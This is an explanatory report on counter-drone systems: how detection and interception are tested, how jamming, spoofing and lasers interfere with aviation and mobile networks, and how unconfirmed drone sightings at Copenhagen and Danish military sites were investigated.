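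### Experiments with published numbers

University researchers generally publish their results, including the bad ones, but their experiments are much smaller than the government programs.

Tests of radio receivers usually check whether the receiver can tell a drone from background signals such as Wi-Fi. In *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026) added a case that earlier studies rarely isolated, in which the controller is on but the drone is off. This could happen when a hobbyist near an airport switches on the controller to check its battery. The team, based at George Mason University and funded by Cybastion Technology, recorded three consumer drones indoors over 20 rounds.

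They first trained a detector on only two conditions: a controller linked to an active drone, and background signals. It confirmed 59 of 60 scans with a linked drone and rejected all 20 background scans. Balanced accuracy is the average of those two success rates, so (98.3 + 100) ÷ 2 gives 99.2 percent, or 0.992. The researchers then gave the same detector 60 scans in which only the controller was on, and it confirmed a drone in 30 of them. (Their counts for the three models, 19, 6 and 2, add up to 27, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

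Including controller-only scans in the training reduced false confirmations, but the rate was still 35 percent. Adding a stricter rule that let the detector defer a decision lowered the rate to 5 percent. However, the share of linked drones the detector confirmed fell from 90 to 40 percent, and it left 42 percent of all scans undecided.

Most of the errors came from one model, the DJI Phantom 3. With the other two models, the detector confirmed 39 of 40 linked drones and wrongly confirmed one of 40 controllers, with or without the stricter rule. That is a good result, but with one error in 40, the true error rate could be above 10 percent.

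The scans were also slow, averaging 83 seconds for a full scan and 29 seconds for a shortened one, largely because the equipment took time to start up, retune and save files. In the earlier example, defenders had 30 seconds to decide about a drone flying at 50 meters per second, and the short scan alone would use almost all of that time. A commercial product would presumably be faster. The receivers were also only 1.5 to 2.5 meters from the drones, so the experiment cannot show how well the detector would work at a kilometer.

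In cities, buildings block radar's direct view of drones. Liyanage, Kurukulasuriya and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar*, built a small radar that detects the repeating pattern of spinning propellers in echoes that have bounced off walls. Most of the team was at the University of Moratuwa in Sri Lanka, and one member also worked for a wireless company. They tested it on five drones indoors and outdoors, with metal cabinets, doors and walls in the way.

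The radar detected 87 percent of the drone samples and correctly dismissed 80 percent of the samples without a drone. Detection rates for individual drone models ranged from 60 percent, for a small one, to 97 percent. Using four receiving antennas instead of one raised overall accuracy from 74 to 86 percent.

The study also reports a precision of 81 percent, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Given the other two rates, that precision implies that about half of the test samples contained a drone, but the overall accuracy of 86 percent implies that at least four in five did. Drones are far rarer than either estimate on a real street, and if one sample in 100 contained a drone, the same radar would have a precision of about 4 percent. The test drones also stayed in place with only their propellers turning, and the radar was designed for a range of 30 meters. The experiment is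 decent evidence that the propeller signal survives reflection, which is what the researchers wanted to know, but weak evidence about protecting a city.

Weather affects how well cameras detect drones, but testers can't control it outdoors. *Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026), a German Aerospace Center study, used a video game engine to render simulated city scenes in clear weather and again with rain, fog, snow or falling leaves. The camera and the drone's path stayed the same, so any change in performance had to come from the weather. Averaged over several widely used image-recognition programs, snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of detections that were false hardly changed. An operator who judges a camera by its false alarms might therefore not notice that it is missing more drones in bad weather.

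Training on the simulated weather made the programs somewhat better on real photographs, though the gains were uneven. The researchers also compared real summer and winter recordings from the same camera positions. At one site, a program designed for cluttered backgrounds missed 31 percent of the drones in summer and 21 percent in winter. Trees in the background make drones harder to see, and bare branches probably hide them less. A winter test could therefore overstate how well a system will work in summer. The team had very few real pictures of drones in bad weather, and the simulation left out effects such as raindrops on the lens.

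Drones that appeared small in images were a bigger problem than the weather. In a set of photographs with many distant drones, the same program missed 3 percent of the drones that appeared largest and 74 percent of those that appeared smallest. Searching each photograph in overlapping tiles reduced misses among the smallest to 43 percent, but it raised the share of false detections from 24 to 43 percent and the processing time from 12 milliseconds to over 50. These figures are for single images. Video provides many chances to detect the same drone, though those chances are not independent.

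Event cameras may do better at long range. They record changes in brightness at each pixel with microsecond timing, which is fast enough to pick up the flicker of propellers even when the drone covers only a few pixels. *EventRadar* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a miss rate below 1 percent on recordings of drones 700 to 1,500 meters away. This is much better than the German figures, but the two teams used different sensors and recordings, so the comparison cannot show which approach is better.

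Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, argue that developers of machine-learning systems for counter-drone defense can reach a high accuracy figure by adjusting the test data or the measure until they get the result they want. In one of their two scenarios, a start-up wins a contract with a detector trained only on fixed-wing drones, and the detector fails when attackers send a rotary-wing drone. In the other, an army requires 85 percent accuracy. The manufacturer reaches that figure with recordings made in perfect weather and refuses to reveal how it ran the tests, citing trade secrets. The system then fails in a hailstorm.

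Both scenarios are invented, so they cannot show how often this happens, but it can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a detector's true detection rate is 80 percent, and its maker runs ten test sessions of 20 flights each. There is about a 90 percent chance that at least one session will show a detection rate of 90 percent or better. If the brochure reports only the best session, its figure will be accurate for that session but misleading about the detector's usual performance.

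Janssens and Middeldorp want developers to register their test designs before running the tests, as many medical researchers do, so that buyers can see what was tried and what was left out. Registration would have helped in their first scenario only if someone had read the registered design and asked about rotary-wing drones. It would not have stopped the employee in their second scenario from falsifying the data.

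### Trials of equipment that stops drones

Public results on interception are more limited than those on detection. The FAA (2023) told Congress that it began evaluating equipment for stopping drones in June 2022. The equipment selected at that point included radio jamming that did not target satellite navigation, electronic takeover, nets, and nets carried by another drone. Three of the nine products finished the evaluation, about half the rate for detection equipment. With so few products, one more success would have raised the rate from 33 to 44 percent.

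The FAA noted in its earlier letter that stopping a drone depends on first detecting it accurately. If a sensor catches 90 percent of drones and a jammer stops 80 percent of those it is aimed at, together they stop 72 percent. When the crew already knows where the target is, a trial measures only the jammer's 80 percent. The COURAGEOUS trials measured only detection. The COURAGEOUS researchers call this separation "highly artificial" and want future tests to cover the whole engagement chain.

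The public tends to learn only whether a military trial succeeded. In March 2026, American officials tested the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and defense officials called the test a success, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The test was meant to resolve the FAA's concerns about danger to aircraft, so even a complete success would not show how often the laser brings down a drone. The FAA did not discuss the results publicly at the time.

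The Department of Homeland Security has also tested kinetic interception, in which something physically strikes the drone. In November 2026, *DHS tests counter-drone weapons on reservation with focus on kinetic options* (Brest, 2026) reported a trial of several new technologies, mostly kinetic, on the Choctaw reservation. Wreckage can fall on open ground at such a site, so a good result would not show that the technologies are safe to use over a packed stadium.

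NATO holds an annual exercise in which members test whether counter-drone equipment from different makers works together. Success there is evidence that, for example, a German radar can pass tracking data to a Dutch jammer, but not that the jammer is effective against drones.

A perfect score in a demonstration can be weak evidence of reliability if there were few targets, since a weapon that hits 74 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of hitting ten out of ten. Misses matter much more in a mass attack. If the defense fires one shot per drone at twenty drones and the shots are independent, a weapon that hits 95 percent of the time has only about a 36 percent chance of stopping them all, and one that hits 74 percent of the time lets about five through on average. Trials against one drone at a time also leave out the time pressure of a mass attack.

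### Why scores drop outside the test

In the German camera study, standard image-recognition programs missed about 10 percent of the drones in a collection of photographs that had also supplied some of their training pictures. The same programs missed at least 61 percent in a different collection with more distant drones. Performance also dropped in the controller experiment, where a radio-signal detector with 99 percent balanced accuracy was wrong half the time in a situation missing from its training.

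Test flights are also more regular than real ones. The FAA's drones flew five patterns, and most of the COURAGEOUS flights followed programmed routes. This regularity is useful because two products can only be compared fairly if they face the same flights. But defenders also need to know how a system handles unplanned flying and weather, which are hard to reproduce in repeated tests. COURAGEOUS included police pilots to try to combine some realism with repeatability. People also behave differently in tests. A crew that knows a drone is coming that morning is likely to watch its screens more closely than one on an uneventful night shift.

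Controlled tests cover only the drones that testers own. A fleet of 42 is large for this field, and the academic studies of radio and radar used three and five. Radio receivers that rely on a library of known signals should do best against common models, but the COURAGEOUS researchers note a growing number of modified and homebuilt drones, which often use nonstandard radio protocols. In its 2019 notes, the FAA suggested that buyers ask how often a supplier updates its library.

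Tests usually estimate a system's detection rate much better than its false-alarm rate, because testers can fly a drone 14,772 times but cannot control when birds appear. The hypothetical airport in the earlier calculation needed a false-alarm rate of about 2 in 100,000 harmless tracks to reach 90 percent precision. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system meets that rate, testers would have to record about 150,000 harmless tracks without a single false alarm. At 10,000 tracks a day, that takes 15 days of continuous recording, through any weather and bird migration in that period. Of the academic studies cited here, one had 80 non-drone scans and the other covered a few indoor and outdoor locations.

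None of these tests included an opponent who adapted to the defense. The police pilots flew erratically, but they did not spend weeks studying a particular defense and changing their drones in response, as an enemy army or a well-funded smuggling group could. The results therefore show only how the equipment performed against the drones and tactics used at the time. Equipment can become outdated even without a deliberate opponent, and the FAA warned in 2018 that drone technology was changing so quickly that detection equipment rapidly became obsolete once an airport had installed it.

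## Interference and other side effects of counter-drone equipment

The FAA's airport tests did not establish whether some products failed because they interfered with the airport's own radio signals. Counter-drone equipment has disrupted aviation elsewhere. In March 2025, a counter-drone system near Washington apparently set off collision warnings in airliners about to land. In several parts of the world, transmitters that seem to target drones disrupt satellite navigation on passenger flights. Radio waves and laser light also travel much farther than falling wreckage, the most obvious side effect of stopping a drone.

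### How the effects spread

Satellite navigation is easy to disrupt by accident. Signals from GPS and its European, Russian and Chinese counterparts are extremely weak when they reach Earth and occupy only a few frequency bands, so a jammer that disrupts a drone's receiver also disrupts others nearby. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority warns that large military trials have affected GPS receivers up to 100 nautical miles (185 kilometers) away and at altitudes up to 40,000 feet, according to sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026). The authority attributes a "dramatic increase" in jamming by soldiers and police mainly to the spread of drones. Its circular is numbered 2023, so the increase probably began some years ago.

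Aircraft are much more exposed than people on the ground, because these radio waves travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the Earth blocks them. Over flat ground, a receiver at a height of 10 meters can pick up a ground-level transmitter from up to about 13 kilometers away, while an airliner at 11,000 meters can do so from up to about 430. Whether the signal does harm at that distance depends on its power. Interference weakens with the square of the distance, so a jammer needs 10,000 times the power to have the same effect 100 times farther away. The small jammers in CBO's analysis, which have ranges of 1 to 2 miles, therefore mainly endanger aircraft taking off or landing nearby.

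Jamming a drone's control link affects other users because consumer drones mostly use license-exempt radio bands that also carry Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, and signals for some devices that pilots use to see other aircraft around them. Jamming an intruder could also make a nearby authorized drone less safe by disabling its automatic return home and its geofence, the software boundary that keeps it out of forbidden areas.

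Radio takeover should harm bystanders less than jamming does, since it imitates one drone's link instead of flooding the band, but it still has to transmit. Microwave weapons can damage other electronics inside their spreading beam, and a laser beam that misses continues into the sky behind the target. Defenders can hardly jam a drone's mobile-phone connection without cutting off other phones, and the Russian government has dealt with this by switching off mobile data for whole areas.

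### False collision warnings in Washington

On March 1, 2025, pilots approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received warnings of aircraft that did not exist. A Republic Airways crew alerted at about 1,200 feet reported that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025). A PSA Airlines crew reported two alerts. A month earlier, an airliner operated by PSA had collided with an Army helicopter near the same airport, killing 67 people.

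The alerts came from the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. About once a second, an airliner's TCAS transmits a query at 1030 megahertz, and transponders on nearby aircraft reply at 1090 megahertz. TCAS calculates the distance to the other aircraft from the time the reply takes, and gets its altitude from the reply. It estimates how soon the two could collide. A "traffic advisory" prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, a "resolution advisory" instructs them to climb or descend, usually with well under a minute to spare.

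TCAS cannot verify the source of a reply. Random noise in the band would mostly hide real aircraft, but pulses that resemble replies can make TCAS detect an aircraft that isn't there. If the delay before these replies appears to shrink by one microsecond every second, TCAS calculates an approach speed of 150 meters per second, which is plausible for an aircraft. Several consistent replies in a row are enough to start a track. A transmitter could cause this by emitting pulses near 1090 megahertz, or by transmitting near 1030 megahertz and triggering real transponders at the wrong moments.

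Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for aviation, gave an explanation at a hearing on March 27. He said the Navy and the Secret Service had been testing counter-drone technology, apparently in the same band as TCAS, although the FAA had warned both against using it because of the risk of interference. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this account when Cruz asked him about it. Cruz also said some crews received instructions to descend because the phantom appeared to be above them. Pilots train to follow these instructions immediately, and an aircraft at 1,200 feet has little room to descend.

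In an April 14 letter (House Transportation Committee Democrats, 2025), Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrats on the House transportation and homeland security committees, described the system's use, drawing on an FAA briefing to committee staff. During the first week of March, TCAS gave commercial and Coast Guard aircraft ten false resolution advisories, and three aircraft broke off their landings. At most ten flights therefore received a resolution advisory, but the letter doesn't count flights that received only a traffic advisory, and its figures cover the whole week.

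According to the letter, the FAA used radio measurements to trace the false alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system operating at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the system for a specific frequency range, with filters to keep its signal out of neighboring bands. The Secret Service allegedly agreed to these terms, then operated the system outside them and failed to notify the FAA. The filter requirement suggests the FAA was worried about leakage into the TCAS band. Cruz described a transmission in the band itself, while Funk (2025), in *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts*, reported only "a similar frequency". Larsen and Thompson were still asking which system the Secret Service had switched on, so the exact mechanism remained unclear.

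The Secret Service told FLYING that it "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area on March 1. This contradicts the account Rocheleau confirmed, but not all of Larsen and Thompson's letter, which covered a full week and asked whether the agency had been running a test or responding to a possible drone. The FAA's measurements are the best evidence of which equipment was responsible, but the letter only summarizes them. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Secret Service, had opened an internal investigation by early April.

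False warnings may also make pilots less likely to trust real ones. In late March, a Delta airliner leaving the same airport received a resolution advisory. The crew followed it, then asked controllers whether there really was an aircraft about 500 feet below. The warning was real, because Air Force jets were flying past Arlington Cemetery. Waiting for the controllers' answer before following the advisory would have been dangerous, though the crew's question doesn't prove that the earlier false alerts had damaged their trust.

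### Satellite navigation on passenger flights

Researchers can count disrupted flights because most airliners broadcast their GPS position about twice a second through ADS-B, and volunteers and institutes record the messages with ground receivers. If the reported position quality drops sharply for many aircraft in one area, someone is probably jamming GPS. Several aircraft that appear to jump to the same distant place are probably receiving spoofed signals.

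Felux, Lenders and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Turbulence*, used a network of more than 7,000 receivers to study the spoofing of aircraft in 2024. At the peak around May, they detected spoofing on 1,000 to 1,500 flights a day, mostly near conflicts. By late 2024 the number had fallen to about 500 a day, largely because spoofing declined in the Middle East and around the Black Sea. In December, however, more than 3,000 flights reported false positions inside Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. The researchers fitted a circle to the last true positions of 284 affected aircraft, and its center was in Kaliningrad.

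Sweden and five neighboring countries reported that Russian jamming and spoofing disrupted almost 123,000 flights in the Baltic region from January to April 2025, or about 1,000 a day, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. In April, interference affected more than 27 percent of the region's flights.

Counts based on pilots' reports are much lower. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) reports that EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them on approach. It also quotes a belief that actual incidents are 50 times more frequent, which would mean about 300,000 a year. That factor is only an estimate, and the Baltic figure includes jamming, so the two counts can't be combined.

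The trend also depends on the measure. The airline association IATA recorded 67 percent more jamming reports and 193 percent more spoofing reports than in 2023, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. In *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) found more separate spoofing events in 2025 than in 2024, but a smaller share of flight time with spoofing. That share may have fallen because spoofing declined around Israel, where many airliners fly.

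Airliners usually cope with GPS interference. They have other ways to navigate, and Felux and colleagues note that most passenger aircraft detect spoofing and reject the false position. Smaller aircraft often have less protection. Spoofing can still cause false warnings that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and some equipment seems unable to recover without a restart. Among 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea, 10 percent still reported badly degraded navigation when they reached the ocean. IATA (2026) reports that the worldwide accident rate fell from 1.42 per million flights in 2024 to 1.32 in 2025. Interference has not caused a visible rise in accidents, but the total accident rate is too crude a measure to rule out that it contributed to some.

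### How much of this is drone defense?

Flight data show where a receiver failed but not why someone was transmitting. Lo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, looked for clues in the false tracks. Many spoofers make the receiver believe it is flying in a circle, and the researchers reasoned that the size and speed of that circle should suit the intended target:

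| Region | Width of false track | Speed | Likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2–11 km | about 200 km/h near Smolensk | fixed-wing drones or cruise missiles |
| India-Pakistan border | about 300 m | about 110 km/h | small military drones |
| Myanmar | 60–400 m | about 70 km/h for the largest circle | small consumer drones |

Airliners cruise at about 900 kilometers per hour, so spoofing that simulates a circle flown at 200 makes little sense as an attempt to mislead them. The simulated speed is close to the 185 kilometers per hour of a Shahed-136 attack drone. Rebels fighting Myanmar's military government tend to use small commercial drones, which also suggests that drones are the target there. This is decent evidence that much of the spoofing is drone defense that airliners receive by accident. Romano and colleagues offer a similar explanation for spoofers that make every receiver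 show its location as an airport. Consumer drones have geofences around airports, so a drone that is falsely located at one may land.

Drone defense does not explain all Russian interference. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher at the university, attributes much of the interference to the war in Ukraine but considers interference far from the front, including from Kaliningrad, more likely to be offensive. The same transmitter could serve both defensive and offensive purposes, and none of these studies estimates what share of disrupted flights is due to drone defense.

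Shortly before midnight on May 13, 2026, a medical aircraft took off from Roswell, New Mexico, to collect a patient in Ruidoso. Around midnight the pilots reported that they had lost GPS while the military was jamming it from White Sands Missile Range, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). An air traffic supervisor asked the military to stop, then called back as the aircraft neared Ruidoso to say that jamming could resume. Five minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain, killing all four people on board.

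Investigators had not determined by August what caused the crash. Funk (2026) reported in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* that the pilots had received advance warning of the jamming. AVweb reported that the destination's weather equipment was out of service, which ruled out instrument approaches. Humphreys thinks the jamming was probably "cover jamming", meant to keep separate spoofing tests from misleading civilian aircraft, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). If he is right, the jamming was not drone defense. Congressman Gabe Vasquez nevertheless linked the crash to the closure of El Paso's airspace, which was prompted by a counter-drone laser. He sees the same poor coordination between the military and the FAA in both (Vasquez, 2026).

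The FAA also lacks real-time monitoring for interference and can investigate only after someone reports a problem, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026). Officials cited budget constraints. In October 2026, the FAA began looking for technology to identify and locate radio interference across American airspace (Ryan, *FAA Explores New Interference Detection System*, 2026).

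### Lasers and pilots' eyes

A laser that misses a drone can dazzle a pilot far behind it, and a shiny target can scatter the beam in other directions, the engineer Iain Boyd explains in Scientific American's *How antidrone lasers work*. American pilots reported 12,840 laser strikes in 2024, mostly from handheld pointers. Boyd estimates the power of counter-drone lasers at tens of kilowatts, and a 20-kilowatt beam has four million times the power of a 5-milliwatt pointer.

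After two mistaken laser shots in Texas in February 2026, the government arranged laser tests at White Sands on March 7 and 8. Testers fired the Army's laser at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 for several seconds at the laser's maximum effective range, and defense officials reported no damage, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). Testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets, and an automatic shutoff kept the operator from firing when the system picked up signals from those aircraft. The system once shut down unexpectedly because it had detected an unrelated airplane approaching an airport in Albuquerque, miles away.

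On April 10 the two agencies announced a safety agreement. They concluded in a joint statement (FAA, 2026) that the controls work and that the laser does "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". They have not released the agreement. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force declined to provide it to DefenseScoop but said its framework would apply to any counter-drone system used in the United States.

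The joint statement doesn't include the number of trials, and a perfect record over a few trials would be weak evidence of reliability. It also doesn't include a measurement of how much light could reach a cockpit, and an undamaged fuselage doesn't show that a pilot's eyes would be safe.

The shutoff in the tests responded to signals from aircraft, so an aircraft that transmits nothing may be harder to protect. Funk reported that Army helicopters were still flying over Washington in March 2025 with their location broadcasts off on most missions, until the FAA announced that it would require all aircraft near the airport to broadcast. A Pentagon official said the White Sands tests had included "unknown aircraft" but did not explain how the laser detected them. If the shutoff uses broadcast positions, nearby GPS spoofing could also give it false ones.

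### Emission limits at airports

An airport buying a jammer needs to know how strong the jammer's emissions can be before they threaten aircraft or navigation equipment. The FAA has no such threshold yet. In the July 2026 tests in Florida, its researchers used spectrum analysis to identify risks around airports, and the FAA says this work brought it closer to a threshold.

A useful rule on emissions would probably have to specify frequency, power and distance, as well as how much of the signal may leak into neighboring bands. Emissions that are harmless at one frequency could cause false TCAS replies at another, and the same jammer is more dangerous beside a runway than 5 kilometers away. Under the joint federal process announced in November 2026, the FAA will assess possible disruption to aircraft and navigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Coordinate Counter-Drone Testing and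 Deployment* (2026). The FAA had already reviewed the Washington system, however, and the alleged failure came when the Secret Service ignored the conditions.

### Mobile-internet shutdowns in Russia

Some drones use mobile data to navigate or communicate, so Russian authorities cut it off when they expect an attack. Phone calls still work because they use a parallel network, according to UAS Vision's *Russia Counters Ukrainian Drones by Turning Off Russians’ Mobile Internet*. *Going dark* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025) describes outages in Moscow around the Victory Day parade in May 2025, which spread to almost every region during June and July. The monitoring project Na Svyazi counted more than 2,000 local shutdowns in July, over twice as many as in June (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025).

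Mobile connections carry 50 to 70 percent of Russia's data traffic, according to OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), so shutdowns disrupt much of daily life. During the Moscow shutdowns of March 2026, residents had trouble paying by card, withdrawing cash and finding taxis. One woman said even the "white list" of essential services, which the authorities had promised to keep available, stopped working in her district. Experts quoted by The Moscow Times (2026) estimated that the city's businesses lost 3 billion to 5 billion rubles.

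The benefit of the shutdowns is much less clear. Bob Tollast, a land-warfare analyst, points out in RUSI's *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026) that many Ukrainian drones have several ways to navigate, and that the government has to black out large areas to deny them the phone network. Na Svyazi counts outages but doesn't measure how many drones they stopped. The government may also have other motives. OSW interprets the 2026 shutdowns, which coincided with disruption of the messaging service Telegram, as part of an effort to cut Russians off from independent information. Not all of the cost can therefore be attributed to drone defense.

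### When emission is automatic

Whether automation worsens these harms depends on what triggers the transmission and what can stop it. In the earlier airport example, detection software raised about 52 alarms a day, 50 of them false. If every alarm automatically started a jammer for 30 seconds, the airport would have 26 minutes of jamming a day, 25 of them for birds and ordinary aircraft. If a camera had to independently confirm each alarm first, the total would fall to about one minute. A human operator could reduce it by a similar amount, but only by recognizing the false alarms.

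Automatic triggering could cause less harm than a transmitter that is always on. Lo and colleagues found aircraft receiving false positions throughout the day in Russia, Myanmar and the India-Pakistan border area, which suggests that some spoofers may run continuously. When the main spoofer in the Middle East went from operating almost all day to operating intermittently, fewer flights were affected. But shorter transmissions are harder to predict. Felux and colleagues note that airlines can brief crews about well-known spoofers, while smaller ones that are active less often may surprise them. If a jammer starts when a drone appears, nobody can issue a precise warning hours ahead.

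In New Mexico, people chose when to transmit, and accounts of the Washington case describe an agency switching on a system, so neither case is evidence about automatic triggers. But they do suggest that software could usefully keep a transmitter inside its approved band and stop it from starting until the FAA has acknowledged a notice. That would address both failures alleged in the Washington letter without requiring software to judge whether a drone is hostile.

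## Drone alarms at airports and in cities

At airports, alarms come more often from people who have seen something in the sky than from software, which raised the alarms in the earlier calculations. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* reviewed more than 200 European incidents, 24 percent of them at airports. Only 5 percent of all the incidents, or roughly ten, involved a working detection system. Some reports may have left out equipment that was there, but most of these alarms probably came from people who saw something. European countries also have no common way of reporting drone incidents, so the public record consists largely of press reports and police statements.

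### Copenhagen, September 2025

On the evening of September 22, 2025, an employee at Copenhagen Airport reported two large drones and said they were "not toys". Within minutes the authorities closed the airspace to everything except emergency landings, according to sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn't* (2026), which relays an investigation by the Danish outlet Frihedsbrevet. The closure lasted four hours and, according to Paternoster and Schumann's *Fact-checking Europe's 'drone problem'*, led to at least 109 cancellations and 51 diversions. An alleged drone disrupted Oslo's airport the same night, and the two disruptions together affected more than 20,000 passengers.

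By the next day, officials were treating the drones as fact. Police said a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones over the airport, according to AP's *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). Dawn's *Copenhagen, Oslo airports reopen after drone sightings* quotes Chief Superintendent Jens Jespersen describing "a capable operator" with the will and the tools to show off. One of his reasons was that the drone had turned its lights on and off as it approached. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incident the most serious attack so far on Denmark's critical infrastructure (Burke and Silk, 2025, *Denmark PM*). A week later, Jespersen still assumed there had been drones but told a local advisory council that nothing suggested an intention to harm people or property, according to minutes from Københavns Politi (2025), the Copenhagen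 police.

According to AP, officials decided not to shoot because the airport was full of passengers, planes were on the runways and fuel depots were nearby.

The police then spent nine months interviewing witnesses and reviewing video and technical data on air and ship traffic to find out whether anyone could face criminal charges, according to B.T.'s *Københavns Politi præsenterer konklusioner af droneefterforskning* (2026). On June 25, 2026, Chief Police Inspector Søren Thomassen announced that they could neither confirm nor rule out drone activity in or around the airport. They had no suspects and closed the case, according to Reuters' *No evidence drones shut down Copenhagen Airport* (2026). Judging by the headline of Poulsen's *Politiet fortryder formulering om droner* (2026), the police also regretted the original wording of their statements about drones.

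The airport employee who raised the alarm told investigators that she had never seen a drone in real life. She described a square object about 1.5 meters across with a propeller at each corner, and a smaller, faster, round one. Police interviewed her four times. Experts who analyzed a colleague's phone video concluded that the large light was a training plane from nearby Roskilde and that the small zigzagging one was lens flare, a reflection inside the camera. When she watched the video again with journalists, she agreed that it could easily show a small aircraft. Later that evening, another colleague reported a drone that turned out to be the police helicopter searching for the first ones.

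This kind of mistake is easy to make at night, because an observer who doesn't know how far away a light is can't judge its size or speed. A drone 1.5 meters wide at a distance of 200 meters looks as wide as an 11-meter plane about 1.5 kilometers away. If the drone moves sideways at 7 meters per second, it crosses the field of view as fast as the plane does at about 50 meters per second, a normal speed for a small trainer.

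Lens flare can explain a spot on a video but not something a person saw without a camera, so either the video had influenced the employee's memory or her second object remains unexplained. According to sUAS News, police were clear that there had been no drones. That goes further than Thomassen's statement a month later, perhaps because police could explain this video but not all the other reports that night.

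### Two hundred military reports

In the following days people reported drones over other Danish airports and military bases. The broadcaster TV 2 asked all 12 Danish police districts what they had found. Eight had finished investigating, and none of them could say with certainty that illegal drones had been there, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026). One of them had radar data, phone records, surveillance video and witness statements but could neither confirm nor reject the reports.

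The Danish armed forces reached a different conclusion. The Danish Defence Command's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (Forsvarskommandoen, 2026), an unclassified summary of its own evaluation, says military units sent in nearly 200 reports of objects in the air between September 22 and October 6. According to the summary, soldiers' observations and technical information showed that "in several cases" these were drones, but it doesn't describe the technical information in enough detail for outsiders to check it. The police and the military were mostly looking at different places, and prosecutors need proof against a person, while a base commander only needs to know whether to expect a drone.

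One of the 200 reports may have described a glider, and the Danish armed forces at first had no system for judging how likely it was that a report concerned a drone. Until September 29, they filed every report as a "drone incident", whether or not anyone had validated the observation. They had also sent out extra soldiers to watch the sky, and the number of reports rose during the same period. Nobody knew how much drone activity was normal over Danish bases, so there was no baseline for the 200 reports.

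On September 26, an air base reported drones for about six hours. Defenders tried jamming and, in one case, a shotgun, but nobody found a crashed drone afterwards. At another air base the same day, thermal equipment confirmed drones passing over observation posts, and jamming had no visible effect. Failed jamming proves little either way, because it affects neither a drone on a pre-programmed route nor a star mistaken for one. The same caution applies to the political scientist Michel Liégeois's claim, quoted by Paternoster and Schumann, that drones in Belgium must have been sophisticated because they resisted standard jamming.

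At the Borris training area on September 28, soldiers noticed a flying object and checked a flight-tracking service, which showed an airliner at 2,800 meters. About ten minutes later, soldiers at several places in the camp saw an object that witnesses put at 150 to 200 meters and fired 43 rifle shots at it. sUAS News reports that they probably fired at a Norwegian airliner. Forsvarskommandoen considers that unlikely, since traffic data showed no relevant flights over Borris when the soldiers fired, but it does not establish what they fired at.

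### What an unconfirmed sighting proves

How much a failed search counts against a sighting depends on how often a real drone would have left evidence. Suppose investigators initially give a sighting a 50 percent chance of having been a drone. Finding no proof, such as wreckage or a clear radar track, lowers that probability to 44 percent if a real drone would leave proof in only 20 percent of cases, and to 9 percent if it would do so in 90 percent of cases.

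At an airport without dedicated sensors, the first figure is probably closer to the truth. David Bacci, an Oxford researcher whom Paternoster and Schumann interviewed, points out that standard radar is not configured to detect many small drones and that the pilot may be several kilometers outside the perimeter. If the drone flies back to the pilot, it leaves no physical evidence at the airport.

A drone can be hard to find even after it comes down. On August 4, 2026, an employee at Leipzig/Halle Airport in Germany discovered a drone carrying explosives near a runway, close to a Ukrainian cargo plane, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Drone with explosive device found near Ukrainian plane at German airport* (2026). The same night, an object hit a freight plane that had just aborted a landing, causing slight damage. The object was probably also an explosive drone, according to Bulleri's *Vorfall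 in Leipzig* (2026). Investigators began searching the surrounding area for debris on August 6 but did not find a third drone until August 14. It was in a field west of the airport and carried about 50 grams of suspected military explosive, according to *Neuer Drohnenfund* (2026).

German Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt said the drone at Leipzig's airport seemed designed to get around drone defenses, though he didn't explain how. The case is a reason not to dismiss unconfirmed sightings as panic, but such attacks are rare. A study for Kenniscentrum Bewaken en Beveiligen, a Dutch research center on protective security, found only 34 attacks or attempted attacks involving drones in Europe, North America and Oceania from 2010 to 2025, or about two a year. Germany's air traffic control provider recorded 192 drone-related disturbances at airports in 2025 alone. Even if an average year's two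 attacks had both happened at German airports, they would have made up only about 1% of those disturbances.

### Other sightings in Europe and New Jersey

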